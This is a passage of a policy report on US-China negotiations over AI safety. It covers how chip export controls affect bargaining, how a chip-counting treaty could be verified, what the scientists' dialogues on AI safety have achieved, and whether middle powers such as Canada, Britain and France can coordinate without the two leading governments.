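US export controls on chips are useful in a bargain only if Washington is willing to relax them, and Trump says he wants to keep the lead. An offer to relax them also loses value as China gets more chips from smugglers and its own factories.

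Critics believe export controls have made it harder to agree on limits. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the internet regulator, that some countries use national security as a pretext for denying others advanced technology. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for restrictions as "a trap". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the American approach is undoing progress towards a global safety framework.

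The record does not support the strongest version of this criticism. The controls had been in force for two years when the presidents agreed on nuclear weapons in 2024, and for almost four when they agreed on the incident channel. In November 2026 Xi welcomed Trump to Shenzhen three days after Washington tightened the rules again. But China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures that week, and the trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China also has leverage because it can restrict exports of minerals such as gallium and germanium.

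Inspections would be much harder than a warning line to separate from the chip dispute. A treaty based on counting chips would require China to declare its chips, and an honest declaration would include hundreds of thousands that were smuggled. American investigators could use the serial numbers to trace the sellers. Beijing would therefore have a reason to leave those chips out, but if it did, inspectors would find a gap that looked like evidence of a secret data centre. Negotiators would probably need to offer an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date, or keep the register away from export-control officials.

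The Korea Times column argues that safety talks should be kept separate from the economic contest, so that neither side can use catastrophic risks as bargaining chips. So far the governments have combined the two. Bessent and He handle both subjects, and before the September summit they discussed AI and trade in the same meeting. This gives AI the attention of powerful officials, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the safety talks.

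### What have scientists' meetings changed?

Scientists from rival countries can discuss a danger before their governments are ready to. Leading Chinese and Western researchers meet and publish joint statements through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. Participants have included two Turing Award winners, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. Their March 2024 meeting in Beijing produced the red lines described earlier, on self-copying and other dangers. Later statements, from Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025, called for emergency preparedness and for red lines that states could verify.

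The Beijing statement had no visible effect on the official talks in Geneva two months later, where China's delegation treated loss of control as an academic matter. Since then, Chinese policy has moved closer to the scientists' position. The internet regulator's updated safety framework stresses the need to monitor whether AI could advance beyond human control. The number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety published each month also rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia AI.

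It is hard to say how much of this the dialogues caused. Chinese officials could have reached the same view from the spread of AI agents, the incidents of 2026 or their own companies' progress. The dialogues have not produced a comparable shift in the White House, where the change of policy in 2026 followed a new American model. The dialogues' clearest contributions are personal contacts and a set of draft rules that scientists from both countries have already accepted. Bengio now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel and addressed the Security Council in September. Such meetings could help most by bringing the two governments' estimates of *r* in the earlier calculation closer together, but that will matter only if officials believe the scientists.

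### Could middle powers act without the two leaders?

The United States and China host about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity and released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, compared with 13 from the rest of the world, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*. Even if every other country agreed to stop training frontier models, most of the danger would remain. At a meeting in Ottawa, one policy adviser said "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause, BetaKit reported.

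Middle powers control some things the leaders need. The Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, signed the September appeal. South Korea and Japan, which also matter to the chip supply chain, were not among the first signatories. But middle powers also depend on American models. In summer 2026, Anthropic refused for the first time to give the British safety institute access to its latest model, according to The National's *As Trump’s America goes it alone on AI* (2026). A coalition that cannot test the leading models would struggle to set credible rules for them.

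Some proposals would reduce this dependence by having middle powers build frontier models together. The European Council on Foreign Relations wants the EU to start a club that would share the costs. Members would gain bargaining power, but the club would also add another competitor to the race unless it accepted limits of its own. Canada's spending shows how easily the economic aim can dominate. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that the country is putting $150 million into Bengio's work on safer AI and $1.6 billion into the AI developer Cohere.

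Without the two leading governments, a coalition can still share information and deal with companies directly. In November 2026, France led a declaration endorsed by Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and others, as well as by Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere. They promised early warnings of serious cyber and loss-of-control incidents, and a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, which would make it easier to compare models. Companies based in the United States can therefore join a scheme that the US government has not joined. But the declaration is voluntary, and Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, said it would never work without regulators to follow it up (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

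Members could provide those regulators themselves, for instance by requiring any company that sells to their citizens to report incidents. Britain is considering a law on incident reporting, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Britain did not sign the Norwegian-Finnish appeal, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN that his country would lead work on a global agreement. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans to make AI a central topic. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so Britain could present them with a joint proposal from the middle powers, though either could block it.
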